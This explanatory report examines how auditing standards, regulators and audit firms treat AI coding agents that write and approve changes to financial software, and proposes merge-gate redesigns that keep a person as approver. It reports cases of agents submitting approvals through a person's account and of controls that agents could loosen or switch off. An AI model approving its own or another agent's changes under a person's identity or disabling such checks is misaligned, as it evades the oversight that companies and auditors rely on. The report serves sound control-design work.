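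Qualtrics, a software company, disclosed a material weakness for 2022 in how it assessed risks to its IT general controls, including access and change management controls for the software it uses for its accounts. Its auditor, KPMG, gave an adverse opinion (Appel, 2023).

Super Micro Computer's *2025 Form 10-K* states that the server maker had not properly identified, designed or implemented IT general controls for certain systems that support its financial reporting. Its controls over conflicting duties were also deficient. Management nevertheless concluded that the financial statements were fairly presented.

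To repair the weakness, Super Micro reviewed all its systems to find which needed IT general controls, and brought more applications under them. It also paid more attention to change management, to how it grants access, and to "firefighter" access, the powerful temporary rights that staff use in an emergency. But CFO Dive reported that the auditor, BDO, had issued adverse opinions for both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, and that the weaknesses remained on March 31, 2026. Part of the delay may come from the redesign of the company's central accounting and operations system. New controls must also run long enough for management to test them.

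CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, disclosed in its *2025 Annual Report* that it had ineffective IT general controls, insufficient segregation of duties and too few qualified accounting, finance and operations staff. It attributed these weaknesses to its past as a private company and its rapid growth (revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025), and reported that they had caused no material misstatement. The company was introducing controls over access and program changes, separating conflicting duties and hiring more staff, but the weaknesses remained at the end of 2025. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave still listed its ability to remediate them among its uncertainties.

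These disclosures describe the failed controls in general terms, so an investor cannot tell whether a particular developer could install code alone, or what such a developer might have changed.

### Has any company named AI agents?

None of these four companies mentions AI agents in its description of what went wrong. Four companies are far too few to show that no company has, and their weaknesses date from 2022 to 2025, before GitHub's review agent could satisfy a merge gate.

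There are other reasons to expect few mentions. Companies have to disclose material weaknesses publicly, but auditors report lesser deficiencies only to management and the audit committee. Companies also normally describe the control that failed, not the tool involved. If an agent approved revenue code through a manager's account, the company might report only "insufficient segregation of duties". Most companies whose financial year ends in December will file their 2026 annual reports in early 2027. Those reports will be the first to cover a year-end at which Copilot's approvals could satisfy a gate.

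### Are these old failures that agents repeat faster?

Sceptics can object that agents have added little except speed, and KPMG's 2024 paper supports this view. According to the paper, change-management weaknesses often arise because companies fail to separate development access from production access, and change-management deficiencies had already increased as companies gave developers more control over releases. Manji found no new kind of failure at Bashi AI, and the definitions in AS 2201 fit all nine deficiencies without amendment.

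But speed can change the severity of an old deficiency. Suppose one change in 10,000 contains a material error that the approval step misses. The chance of at least one such error among *n* changes is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*

| Changes a year | Chance of at least one missed material error |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 33% |
| 40,000 | 98% |

The approval step is equally good in every row. An auditor might call the possibility remote at 400 changes but could hardly do so at 40,000. The calculation assumes a constant error rate, but the rate may change. The Claude Code team's revert rate, for example, fell as its merges increased. Still, doubling the number of changes while cutting the error rate by 40 percent would produce 20 percent more errors.

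Using agents can also turn an inherent limitation of internal control into a design deficiency. AS 2201 lists collusion among these limitations, which even a well-designed system cannot eliminate. But an employee who directs both the authoring agent and the review agent needs no accomplice to get an improper change approved, and the company can fix this deficiency.

Untracked changes to a review agent are the hardest of the nine to match with an older failure. A company normally knows when one human reviewer has replaced another. But when a vendor replaces a review agent's model, the account name stays the same, so an auditor who sampled approvals from before and after the change would see the same reviewer.

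## What have standard setters and regulators said?

Standard setters have written a good deal about AI but very little about who may approve a software change. The PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting does not mention AI agents, and the SEC's guidance to management dates from 2007. COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI comes closest. It accepts automated validation of some changes, but it is voluntary and does not settle whether an agent can replace the second person who approves billing code. EU financial firms have less freedom because their rules require the person who approves a change to be independent of those who request and implement it.

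Whether a document is binding matters as much as its wording. Auditors of US public companies must follow PCAOB standards, but a PCAOB staff publication gives only the staff's views. A company can depart from voluntary guidance if its controls still work.

### The PCAOB's staff publications

The PCAOB has so far dealt with companies' use of AI mainly through its staff. In 2024, staff asked audit firms and public companies about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) described the use of generative AI as limited but evolving quickly, and said the PCAOB was assessing whether to issue guidance or change its standards. The update presented the views of staff and is not binding.

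Most of the generative AI uses that PCAOB staff reported were administrative work and research, according to *PCAOB releases report on auditors and generative AI* (2024), a summary by Wisconsin's institute of accountants (WICPA). The staff stressed human involvement and expected AI to assist people rather than replace them. Their report came out more than two years before Copilot's approval could satisfy a merge gate, so they were probably not thinking of agents that approve revenue code.

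PCAOB inspectors listed companies' use of technology such as AI among their considerations for 2025, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Staff Outline 2025 Inspection Priorities*. An audit team might therefore have to explain to an inspector how it dealt with a client's AI agents, even though no standard sets out how to do so.

The PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026) summarises talks with more than 250 audit committee chairs, who increasingly want their auditors' views on how AI may affect financial reporting and controls. It is another staff view and does not include the auditors' answers.

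### The PCAOB's agenda and its chair

In 2026, the PCAOB asked the public for the first time what should be on its agendas. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* lists technology and AI as one of five themes in 71 earlier comment letters on the board's broader strategy. Commenters asked for clear guidance on practical use. In October, Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input* that data and technology is now a research topic, but not a standard-setting project.

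The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes those projects, which cover the letters auditors write for underwriters, auditor independence, fraud, companies' breaches of the law, and doubts about whether a company can stay in business. None would amend AS 2201. The fraud project could still become relevant, because the staff will consider how technology affects the auditor's duties regarding intentional misstatements. Such a misstatement could arise if a developer directed two agents to push through a change that falsifies revenue.

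The staff also plan guidance on what the PCAOB calls "super intelligence". It would cover how a company's use of this technology in financial reporting affects the audit, and how auditors may use it themselves. The PCAOB does not define the term, which AI researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than people. An ordinary review agent probably counts, since the PCAOB lists "super intelligence" with data analytics and automation among the technologies companies increasingly use. The guidance has no publication date, so auditors may well have to complete their 2026 audits without it.

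In September 2026, Hood (2026) reported in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios (Jim) Logothetis, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job. He had earlier stressed the importance of human judgement in auditing, according to CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be a black box, chair says*. His remarks were about auditors and do not change the standards, but one could make a similar argument for having a person approve revenue code.

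### The SEC's guidance to management

In 2007, the SEC issued interpretive guidance on how management should evaluate internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). Companies may use another method, but an evaluation that follows the guidance satisfies the SEC's annual requirement. Under the guidance, management identifies the risks of a material misstatement, decides whether its controls address them, and gathers more evidence where the risk is higher.

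The SEC does not prescribe a list of controls. Management needs to evaluate only the IT general controls that its other controls rely on. At the company that sells card terminals, these would include controls over changes to the billing code.

The guidance also treats people's assessments of controls they perform as less objective than assessments by others. By the same reasoning, a review agent's report on its own accuracy would be weak evidence that its reviews work.

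The Securities Exchange Act requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation covers a class of transactions in advance. For example, finance might let the billing system record every sale at list price without asking anyone. A company could argue that a policy allowing an agent to approve low-risk code changes is also a general authorisation.

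The analogy is imperfect because the clause is about transactions, while a code change affects how the system treats every later transaction. Such a policy also could not include the accounting judgement needed for a discount that marketing had not yet introduced.

### The AICPA's practice aid and SOC 2

The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, sets auditing standards for private companies. In October 2026, it published a practice aid on AI in financial statement audits. According to *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use* (Bramwell, 2026), the aid mainly covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting or controls, and auditors' use of AI-related technology. An agent that approves billing changes would fall under companies' use of AI.

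AICPA practice aids are not authoritative. Auditors may find them useful but have to comply with the auditing standards, which for a listed US company are the PCAOB's. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

The AICPA also publishes the criteria for SOC 2, the examination that Bashi AI was preparing for. Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test and approve software changes, among other steps, to meet its objectives. It does not require two people, or even that the approver be someone other than the author. The AICPA adds "points of focus", such as approving changes before they go live and having a process for emergency changes, but companies do not have to meet every one.

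As in an audit of ICFR, the auditor starts from the controls the company has described, so a company that relies on a review agent would have to disclose this and show that it meets the criterion. Segregation of duties can still come up because the AICPA built COSO's principles into the SOC 2 criteria.

A favourable SOC 2 report would not be enough to show that a company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is effective. If a vendor runs a company's billing system, the company's auditor normally wants a SOC 1 report, which covers the vendor's controls relevant to its clients' financial statements.

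### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Companies typically use COSO's framework to assess ICFR, so COSO's view of AI carries particular weight. In February 2026, COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), which applies the framework to generative AI, including agents that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The guidance keeps the framework's five components and 17 principles and explains what each means for this technology. Three of its authors are academics, and the other two work at EY and Meta.

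| Component | Principles | An expectation relevant to code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1 Integrity; 2 Oversight; 3 Structure and authority; 4 Competence; 5 Accountability | Every AI tool has a named owner with authority to change it |
| Risk assessment | 6 Objectives; 7 Risks; 8 Fraud; 9 Significant change | The company reassesses risk before a new model or prompt affects operations |
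| Control activities | 10 Choice of controls; 11 General technology controls; 12 Policies and procedures | People check AI output in proportion to the risk |
| Information and communication | 13 Relevant information; 14 Internal communication; 15 External communication | Records show the prompts, outputs and model version |
| Monitoring activities | 16 Evaluations; 17 Deficiencies | The company tracks accuracy continuously and tests it separately from time to time |

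COSO's guidance on generative AI is voluntary and does not amend its 2013 internal control framework. Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI* mentions the guidance's "minimum control expectations", which sounds like a requirement, but Emett and colleagues describe the examples in the appendix that contains these expectations as illustrative. An auditor might use the document as a benchmark, but a company that departs from it does not automatically have a control deficiency.

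The guidance advises companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs validation, because wrong output can sound confident. It also warns that models and prompts change often and that automation can multiply small errors. But it says AI can help control AI, for example by comparing the outputs of several models. The guidance is therefore fairly compatible with using review agents, though its warnings are reasons to check them closely.

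### Is a code review a workflow step or a judgement?

Emett and colleagues sort AI by what it does and give each of eight capability types its own risks and suggested controls.

| Capability type | Example |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Collecting details from customers' support emails |
| Data transformation and integration | Giving products the same categories on several sales platforms |
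| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching suppliers' invoices to purchase orders |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running reconciliations, assigning follow-up tasks and compiling the results |
| Judgement, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting customer demand |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Finding signs of equipment failure in sensor data |
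| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condensing new privacy rules for a compliance officer |
| Human–AI collaboration | Writing code for a programmer, who then reviews it |

Only the last example involves writing code. The programmer who asks the AI to write the code also reviews it, and no second person is involved. The example illustrates a common use of AI but doesn't cover how companies should divide duties.

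An agent that writes a change, runs the tests and merges the result best fits the paper's workflow orchestration category. An agent that reviews changes is harder to classify as either workflow orchestration or judgement, and the choice affects whether a person is needed. For workflow orchestration, the paper suggests testing and approving the rules that the agent follows, but does not ask for a person to check every item. For judgement, it says that only qualified personnel should approve the AI's output and that their independence is critical.

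The bundle discount involves both types of task. Sending the pull request to a reviewer and checking that its tests passed are workflow steps. Deciding whether "$240 off support" justifies recording less support revenue is an accounting judgement. The guidance therefore gives a company some basis for automating the routine steps, but little for letting an agent make the accounting judgement.

### What COSO expects of autonomous workflows

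Emett and colleagues see misrouted work as the main risk in autonomous workflows. An agent may apply a policy incorrectly or route a task in a way that breaches segregation of duties, and a change to its routing rules may go live without approval.

They suggest that companies name a steward for each workflow, test routing changes in a simulation, and require several people to approve them. Users should be able to see why the agent routed an item as it did. The company would then audit the outcomes and study how often people override the agent.

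The Claude Code team's classifier, which determines how many people must approve a change, is a routing system of this kind. Under COSO's guidance, a company using such a classifier for billing code would test it on difficult cases before relying on it. One test could be a change that looks like simple arithmetic but moves revenue between products. If the classifier required no human approval for that change, the company would find the flaw before it affected the accounts.

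In one of the guidance's examples, a similar problem arose when an AI system assigned a control-testing project to a junior employee because someone had tagged the reviewers' expertise incorrectly. The steward added a second check for high-risk and SOX-related work. The change was meant to correct the routing, but it also ensured that someone competent would examine the most important items.

The paper evidently allows for some approvals without a person, because one of its suggested metrics is the percentage of auto-approved transactions that stay within the rules. In another example, an AI agent posts reconciled items to the accounts by itself if it is confident enough of the match and finds no policy exceptions. People review the rest. Changing the confidence threshold requires approval from more than one party, and the company samples later postings to check their accuracy.

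A company could design a merge gate the same way, with an agent approving changes when its confidence is high. But an invoice's match to a purchase order is easier to verify than a code review, because both documents state an amount. A wrong match also usually affects one entry, whereas a wrong billing change affects every sale until somebody corrects it. A confidence threshold that works for reconciliation may therefore be much too permissive for code.

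### Segregation of duties when one person configures the agents

Emett and colleagues advise companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. If the technical lead writes the review agent's instructions, someone else should make the final decision on the changes it reviews.

Bashi AI's arrangement would not have met this expectation because the technical lead both briefed the agents and controlled the account they used for approvals. Giving the agents separate identities would not alone have changed that.

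The guidance is less helpful when two agents review each other's work. It tells companies to identify and count conflicts of duties that AI introduces, but gives no test for recognising one. Companies have to decide for themselves whether two agents with different accounts but the same model or operator are separate enough. The guidance lists "multi-model validation" among the leading ways to obtain evidence about AI controls and describes the models as "independent", although Gorbett and colleagues found that even models from different families share many errors.

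The guidance is also limited in scope. It leaves out established advice on ordinary IT general controls, including change management that does not involve AI and segregation of duties in companies' central accounting systems, but still treats those controls as necessary. A company therefore cannot use the guidance as permission to drop an existing rule that a second person approves billing changes.

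### Changes to models and prompts

The guidance is much more specific about changes to the AI itself. Emett and colleagues want companies to treat models, prompts and their settings as controlled configuration, with restricted access, version histories, documented approvals and a way to restore the previous version. In areas of significant impact, the records should be complete enough for an investigation or audit, and could include prompts, outputs, model versions and the tools the agent used.

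This would address untracked changes to a review agent. It would also keep the agent from approving changes to its own instructions, as long as someone else gives the documented approval.

Changes by vendors bypass the company's own approval process. For these changes, the paper suggests that companies may need contractual notice or independent verification, and that they validate updates before deployment. In one of its cases, an update to a vendor's text-recognition software made a contract-reading tool less accurate. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the company restored the old version within 24 hours.

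The quick rollback is encouraging, but quarterly monitoring could be too slow for a review agent. A replacement model introduced in October might review thousands of changes before the next check. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, a rollback may be impossible, so the company would also need a way to send changes to human reviewers while it tests the new model.

### Reliance and the evidence an auditor would expect

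Emett and colleagues also offer a working definition, under which management relies on AI in ICFR when it uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. In their example, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the entries using only the AI's output. If the person responsible instead repeats all or a sample of the matches and documents the review, the company is not relying on the AI in this sense.

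A reviewer who approves a code change after reading only the agent's findings is relying on the agent, while one who also compares the new allocation with the accounting rule has independent evidence about at least that part of the change. The company would need a decision record of what the reviewer checked to show which of these happened.

Where a company relies on AI, the paper calls for the usual standard of evidence for ICFR, including a record of the model version, prompt and configuration. It also calls for a clear reason for the sample tested and an explanation of how staff resolved exceptions. This supports treating a review agent as a control that the company must test, even when a person gives the final approval.

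The paper suggests that the meaning of "control failure" may have to change because AI gives probabilistic results. Companies could set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage, rather than asking only whether a control passed or failed. For code review, an acceptable percentage could be misleading. If a company makes 4,000 changes a year, 2 percent of them are wrong, and its review agent misses 5 percent of the wrong ones, about four wrong changes a year would still get through. Under AS 2201, the auditor would have to consider how large a misstatement those changes could cause.

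### Professional bodies and international standards

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), one of COSO's sponsors, publishes a voluntary framework for auditing AI that covers governance, management and internal audit. Its professional standards concern the independence of internal auditors rather than of code reviewers. Under those standards, an internal auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if the auditor was responsible for the activity being audited within the previous 12 months. An internal auditor who ran the company's review agent during that period should therefore not give assurance that it works.

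Under COBIT 2019, ISACA's voluntary framework for managing IT, companies should evaluate and authorise change requests, and check that someone authorises emergency changes after they are made. The framework predates coding agents. A company could use an agent to evaluate a request, but would still have to decide who may authorise it.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that many countries have adopted. Its standard on assessing risks, ISA 315, requires auditors to identify the IT general controls that address relevant IT risks. One example in an appendix is separating access to make changes from access to move them into production. A pipeline that deploys code under its own account can provide that separation even if an agent writes the code. The example leaves open whether an agent may review the code before deployment.

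The voluntary guidance on the Corporate Governance Code from the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) includes new technologies such as AI among the risks whose controls a board might consider material. A UK board could therefore decide that its declaration should cover the controls over coding agents, but the Code leaves that choice to the board. The FRC also published guidance on AI in audit in 2025, which is less relevant to companies because it concerns the tools that auditors use.

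### The EU's rule on independent approval

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial entities since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to all their IT systems in a controlled manner, whether or not those systems affect their financial statements.

Article 17 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, a technical standard under DORA, requires financial entities to have mechanisms that keep the functions that approve changes independent of the functions that request and implement them. Companies subject only to SOX can argue that another control compensates for weak separation, but Article 17 is binding law, and a compensating control would not remove the obligation. Smaller entities under DORA's simplified regime must still approve and test changes, but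 their rule has no equivalent clause on independent functions.

If a bank's development team operates both the agent that writes a change and the agent that gives the only approval, the team controls both implementation and approval, which seems incompatible with the rule. Using a different model for the review would not help, because the rule concerns the independence of functions.

The answer would be less clear if a separate change-control department operated the review agent. The department might be independent of the developers, and the article does not state that a person must approve each change. But the bank would have to show that the developers could not influence the agent's instructions or permissions. It would also need someone to take responsibility for the agent's decisions, since DORA gives the bank's management body ultimate responsibility for managing IT risk.

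Some human reviews might not satisfy the rule either. Two developers on the same team may approve each other's pull requests, but it is debatable whether they belong to independent functions. The department that requests a change also should not be its only approver. In the billing example, marketing requested the new offer, so an accountant in finance could approve the allocation without being part of the requesting or implementing function.

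### The nearest wording on an agent as approver

None of AS 2201, the SEC's 2007 guidance, CC8.1, Article 17 of the DORA standard or COSO's guidance states that an AI agent may be the approver. The nearest wording is in COSO's guidance, where Emett and colleagues write under principle 11 that automated development and release practices should include "independent validation steps (human or automated)" for changes related to AI.

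The words in brackets show that COSO does not consider a person necessary for every independent check, so a company that wants an agent to approve billing changes could cite them. But the sentence is about validation, or checking that a change works as intended. The same passage lists documented approvals separately and does not specify who gives them.

The sentence also concerns changes to AI systems, such as a new model or prompt. A pull request that alters revenue allocation changes ordinary software, even if an agent wrote it. One could read "AI-related changes" to include code written by AI, but the surrounding text is about controlling models and their configurations, and the document excludes change management unrelated to AI from its scope.

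Principle 10, by contrast, suggests separating AI assistance from authoritative decisions in areas of significant impact, to guard against undue reliance on AI. Revenue code at a listed company would often count as such an area. The two passages are compatible if an agent validates the change and a person decides whether to accept it.

For now, a listed company that wants an agent to give the only approval has to justify the design to its auditor under AS 2201's general requirements. It would be wise to do so before the design takes effect, because otherwise the auditor might reject it after months of production changes have been approved that way.

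## What do audit and advisory firms recommend?

Audit and advisory firms broadly agree that companies should limit each AI agent's access, have people oversee important output, and control changes to models and prompts. They say much less about who may approve a software change. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) comes closest to allowing an agent to approve one, because it lists the authorisation of changes among the controls that AI could perform. But none of the main publications from the four largest firms (KPMG, Deloitte, PwC and EY) settles whether an agent could give the only approval for a change to billing code.

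### Advice from firms that also sell it

The firms' publications can help a company anticipate its auditor's questions, but they do not bind the auditor. For example, in Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner's *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, Deloitte states that it is not giving professional advice. Audit teams follow PCAOB standards and their firm's internal methods, so a company cannot defend its merge gate just by citing an article from its auditor's website.

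Stone, Pledger and Heiken (2026), three advisers at PwC, write in *The Gatekeeper is leaving* that many audit firms' methods now call for testing application controls through the screens that people use. They think these methods need to change because agents often bypass the screens.

The firms also earn money from the problems they describe. Steele and colleagues offer Deloitte's help with COSO's guidance, although independence rules may prevent the firm from providing some services to its own audit clients. Stone and colleagues claim that AI can write a connection between two systems but cannot reason about its effects on the accounts. They conclude that controls experts are becoming more important. The claim benefits their firm, which sells such expertise, and they cite no test of it.

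### The recommendations compared

KPMG has published the most. Its handbook on internal control covers IT controls in general, its 2024 guide applies them to AI, and its *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) covers agents that work together. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* turns COSO's guidance into six recommended actions. At PwC, Stone and colleagues cover AI-written code, Acciarri and Sullivan's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (2026) covers chains of agents, and *Responsible AI in the software development lifecycle* covers software development as a whole. Crowe, a mid-sized firm, published its advice in Elggren, Qiu and Norton's *AI for ICFR* (2026).

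| Question | KPMG | Deloitte | PwC | Crowe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is an agent? | A "privileged system actor", which may also perform controls | Not classified | A new kind of system that needs an owner | A tool if a person approves its output, otherwise part of an automated process |
| Must a person approve each change? | People validate critical judgements, but AI may authorise changes | Depends on the risk | People review at "critical checkpoints" | People approve all high-risk output and handle exceptions elsewhere |
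| How should access be limited? | To what the task needs | Restrictions on access and acceptable use | The same controls on every route into a system | Limits on who can use tools and change prompts |
| Where should companies look for conflicting duties? | Across the workflow, before deployment | In each use of AI | Across the whole chain of agents | No specific advice |
| How should models and prompts change? | After review and approval | Under change control | With an owner, a registration record and tests | With versions, tests and approval |
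| What evidence should the company keep? | Logs of agents' key actions | Model version, prompts, main inputs and outputs, approvals | Records that reconstruct the whole chain | Data sources, settings, outputs and reviewers' actions |

EY gives more general advice. Its *How CAOs are defining the new model for human/agent workforces*, written for chief accounting officers, calls for clear owners, risk tiers and accountability. Elsewhere, EY says the unclear regulatory position on AI in internal control over financial reporting has made some companies hesitant to deploy it. RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) summarises COSO's documents and adds no advice on agents or code.

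### Could an agent authorise a change?

KPMG's 2024 guide lists controls that AI might carry out by itself, such as writing source code, testing it, authorising change requests and checking for problems before deployment. Together, these examples could cover every step between a business request and the release.

The guide is less permissive than the list suggests. KPMG writes that AI can authorise changes "so that only authorized and properly documented changes are implemented". This could mean that AI approves changes itself, or only that it checks whether someone else has approved them. The guide does not discuss whether one AI system may perform several of these steps for the same change. For changes to AI tools themselves, KPMG expects approval from business or IT stakeholders and wants access to production kept separate from development. The guide is two years old, but KPMG still referred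 companies to it in its *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026).

According to KPMG's handbook, a person performs a manual IT control, while a system performs an automated one "in the same way each time". A review agent fits neither description well, because it is not a person and its verdicts can vary. KPMG also treats re-performance as inapplicable to automated IT controls, but rerunning a review agent on old changes could be one of the most informative ways to test it.

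KPMG's handbook lets management test one approval control across several systems if staff follow the same procedures and use the same tools and type of information. Any deviation then counts as a deficiency for all those systems. A company that uses agents in only some repositories may not meet these conditions. Suppose the company that sells card terminals lets an agent approve changes to invoice layouts but requires a person to approve billing changes. These are probably two controls, and the company should test them separately, because a clean sample made up mostly of layout changes would be weak evidence that the billing approvals work.

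KPMG's predictions about human approval also vary. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025), a summary of a conference panel, predicts a gradual shift from human review to more automated controls. One panellist, Alphabet's controller Amie Thuener, listed a second, independent AI model as one of five ways to check AI output. Four months later, a KPMG principal said in a webcast that there would be a human in the loop "all the time", according to KPMG's *Revolutionizing internal controls* (2026). The two predictions are compatible if people remain involved but stop checking every item.

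Elggren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of human involvement. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each output before anyone uses it. With "human-led agents", a person monitors the process and intervenes when something exceeds a threshold. They consider the first approach standard for high-risk uses and say the second is not yet widespread in finance.

Their risk tiers apply to types of use, and none of their examples involves code. If the terminal company treated all billing changes as one high-risk use, a person would have to approve all 4,000 a year. The company could put routine billing changes in a lower tier, but then much would depend on the person or system that decides which changes are routine.

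Deloitte recommends "appropriate human oversight" of AI output that could affect material amounts in the financial statements or the controls over relevant systems. This probably covers billing code too. Deloitte does not define "appropriate", so a company could argue for either a review of every change or a periodic check.

Even PwC's paper on software development does not say whether approving a pull request is one of its "critical checkpoints". The firms may not address this partly because they write mainly for finance departments. Most of their examples are about invoices, reconciliations and journal entries, whereas engineers usually run the merge gate.

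### Access through every route

KPMG recommends giving agents only the access they need, making their actions traceable, and letting people intervene or shut them down. It also asks whether agents have their own user IDs and warns that shared service accounts can weaken the audit trail. Bashi AI used a shared login, which would have fallen well short of these recommendations.

Stone and colleagues add that a control must work on every route into a system. Many checks in business software run only on the screens that staff use. An agent typically sends its instructions through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs communicate directly, so it may bypass those checks. PwC's advisers recommend sending a journal entry through the API to see whether the approval control stops it.

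A company should also test its merge gate with an agent's credentials, because a test that uses only the platform's web page and a developer's account might miss an exception that applies to the agent.

AI also makes new routes easy to create, because staff outside IT can now ask for a custom API and get working code in minutes. Stone and colleagues want companies to know who approved and tested each API, where its design is documented and how they will retire it.

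### When permitted steps add up to a conflict

Auditors traditionally look for conflicting duties one identity at a time. Acciarri and Sullivan argue that this misses conflicts that arise when several agents work in sequence. They describe an unnamed technology company, which may be only an illustration, with agents in four business systems:

- The Salesforce agent prepared quotes and, when a deal closed, passed it on.
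- The Oracle agent recorded the revenue.
- The SAP agent bought outside services needed to fulfil the contract.
- The Workday agent updated sales commissions.

No agent had conflicting access, and every access review passed. But after nine months, internal auditors found 87 deals on which the salesperson's commission was larger than the company's margin after outside costs. A deal might have left $3,000 after those costs but earned the salesperson $5,000. Acciarri and Sullivan call this a "composite" violation of segregation of duties.

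The example is not entirely convincing, because four departments staffed by people could have made the same mistake if nobody compared commissions with final costs. The missing comparison was arguably a bigger problem than the lack of separation. The argument is stronger for software changes, because companies separate those steps deliberately.

Suppose the terminal company uses four agents to handle its new bundle offer.

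| Agent | What it may do | What it does with "$240 off support" |
|---|---|---|
| Request agent | Turn messages from marketing into authorised work requests | Authorises a change to the billing code |
| Authoring agent | Edit the billing code | Takes the whole discount off support |
| Review agent | Approve changes it considers low-risk | Approves the change because the totals add up |
| Release agent | Deploy approved changes | Puts the change into production |

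No agent can both write and approve a change, so a review of each account's rights finds no conflict. But one employee runs the orchestrator, the software that assigns work to all four agents, and can edit their instructions. That employee can turn a marketing message into live revenue code without anyone else's agreement.

Acciarri and Sullivan want companies to evaluate the agents' combined actions but do not set out a procedure. One could compare two tests:

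- **Identity test:** for each account, list the steps it may perform and look for a forbidden pair, such as writing and approving.
- **Chain test:** for each change, list who controls the agent or account behind each step, and look for one person or team behind a forbidden pair.

In the example, all four agents pass the identity test, but the change fails the chain test because the same employee controls both the writing and the approval.

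The chain test requires records that link the steps. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend shared identifiers, central logs and a complete inventory of agents, including any that business staff have built without telling IT. Linking the steps may be easier for software than for sales, because pull request and revision identifiers already connect much of the work. Finding out who controls each agent is harder, because an approval log does not show who can edit the agent's instructions.

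KPMG also warns that agents can combine separate roles into one process. It sees more risk if the agents share a model, because one flaw can affect them all. An agent may also accept another agent's wrong output because its task does not include checking that output. The chain test would miss both problems if different teams controlled the agents, so the company would also have to record which model each agent uses.

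PwC advisers Acciarri and Sullivan are more specific than KPMG about the orchestrator. They want it to have the same change management, access controls and monitoring as any other financially significant system, and they ask whether companies include it in their SOX assessment. At the terminal company, the auditor would then examine both the review agent's permissions and who can change the rules that send work to it.

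### Changes to agents and the evidence to keep

The firms agree most closely that companies should control prompts and settings much like code. Elggren and colleagues recommend keeping versions of both, and testing and approving changes before use. Stone and colleagues also want each prompt to have an owner and an approved purpose.

KPMG asks whether the orchestrator can choose a model for each task. If it can, a company that has approved three models might still not know which one reviewed a particular change unless the log records it. For agents supplied by a vendor, KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the relevant risks, so the company's own staff may need to do more checks.

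Companies with thousands of agents may have to automate some of this work. Deloitte's *Automating agentic AI governance for banks* describes pipelines that verify approvals and set up access, monitoring and logging when a bank deploys an agent. Deloitte expects governance would become the main bottleneck if people did all of it by hand.

The evidence a company needs depends on how people oversee the AI. Where a person approves every output, Elggren and colleagues suggest keeping a record of sign-off, re-performance or corroboration for each item. Where a person only monitors the process, they suggest keeping exception logs, a history of changes to the thresholds, and proof that staff resolved alerts on time. Crowe and Deloitte advise companies to reach an early agreement with their auditors on what evidence will be enough.

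KPMG's US SOX leader, Sue King, expects outside auditors to move from testing samples to testing whole populations, according to KPMG's webcast report. This would help them find every change without a logged approval, but not approvals that agents submitted under a person's name, as happened at Bashi AI. Crowe's documented corroboration is closer to a record of the decision, because it could show what the reviewer checked. However, none of the firms' lists explicitly includes checking whether a person or an agent decided to accept the change.

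## How can the approval step be redesigned so that a responsible person decides?

A company can configure its merge gate to require a named person's approval for any change to financially relevant code, and to prevent agents from submitting that approval or loosening the gate. These settings establish who approved a change. To show that the person made a real decision, the company also has to define what an approval means, record what the reviewer checked, and limit how many changes each reviewer gets.

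Code platforms already offer most of the settings this redesign needs, but the full combination is largely untried. Manji's study of Bashi AI ends with an eight-item checklist, and the company routinely used only one of the items. No standard prescribes the audit tests below, which are inferences from the general requirements of AS 2201.

| Measure | Deficiency it addresses | How an auditor could test it |
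|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identities | The platform records an agent's approval as a person's | Match every account to a person or an agent |
| An approval channel only people can use | An agent submits a person's approval | Try to approve with each credential that agents hold |
| A human code owner | An agent's approval satisfies the gate | Work out who owns each financially relevant file |
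| Fresh approval of the latest revision | An approval covers earlier code | Add code after an approval, then try to merge |
| No approval by the requester | One person directs the author and approves the result | Compare requester and approver for every change |
| Gate settings only people can change | An agent can switch off the gate | Try to change a setting from an agent's account |
| Decision records | Nobody can tell who decided, or why | Trace a sample of approvals to what the reviewer checked |

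### Identities and credentials

Giving an agent its own account stops the platform from recording its approvals as a person's. Those approvals may still count, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so the company also needs a gate that doesn't count agents' approvals. Manji suggests putting a session identifier in every review, though he notes that without a separate agent account the identifier is only the agent's own claim.

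The company also has to keep people's credentials away from agents. An auditor could ask where agents run and which access tokens are stored there. If a developer's personal token is among them, an agent can approve changes in her name.

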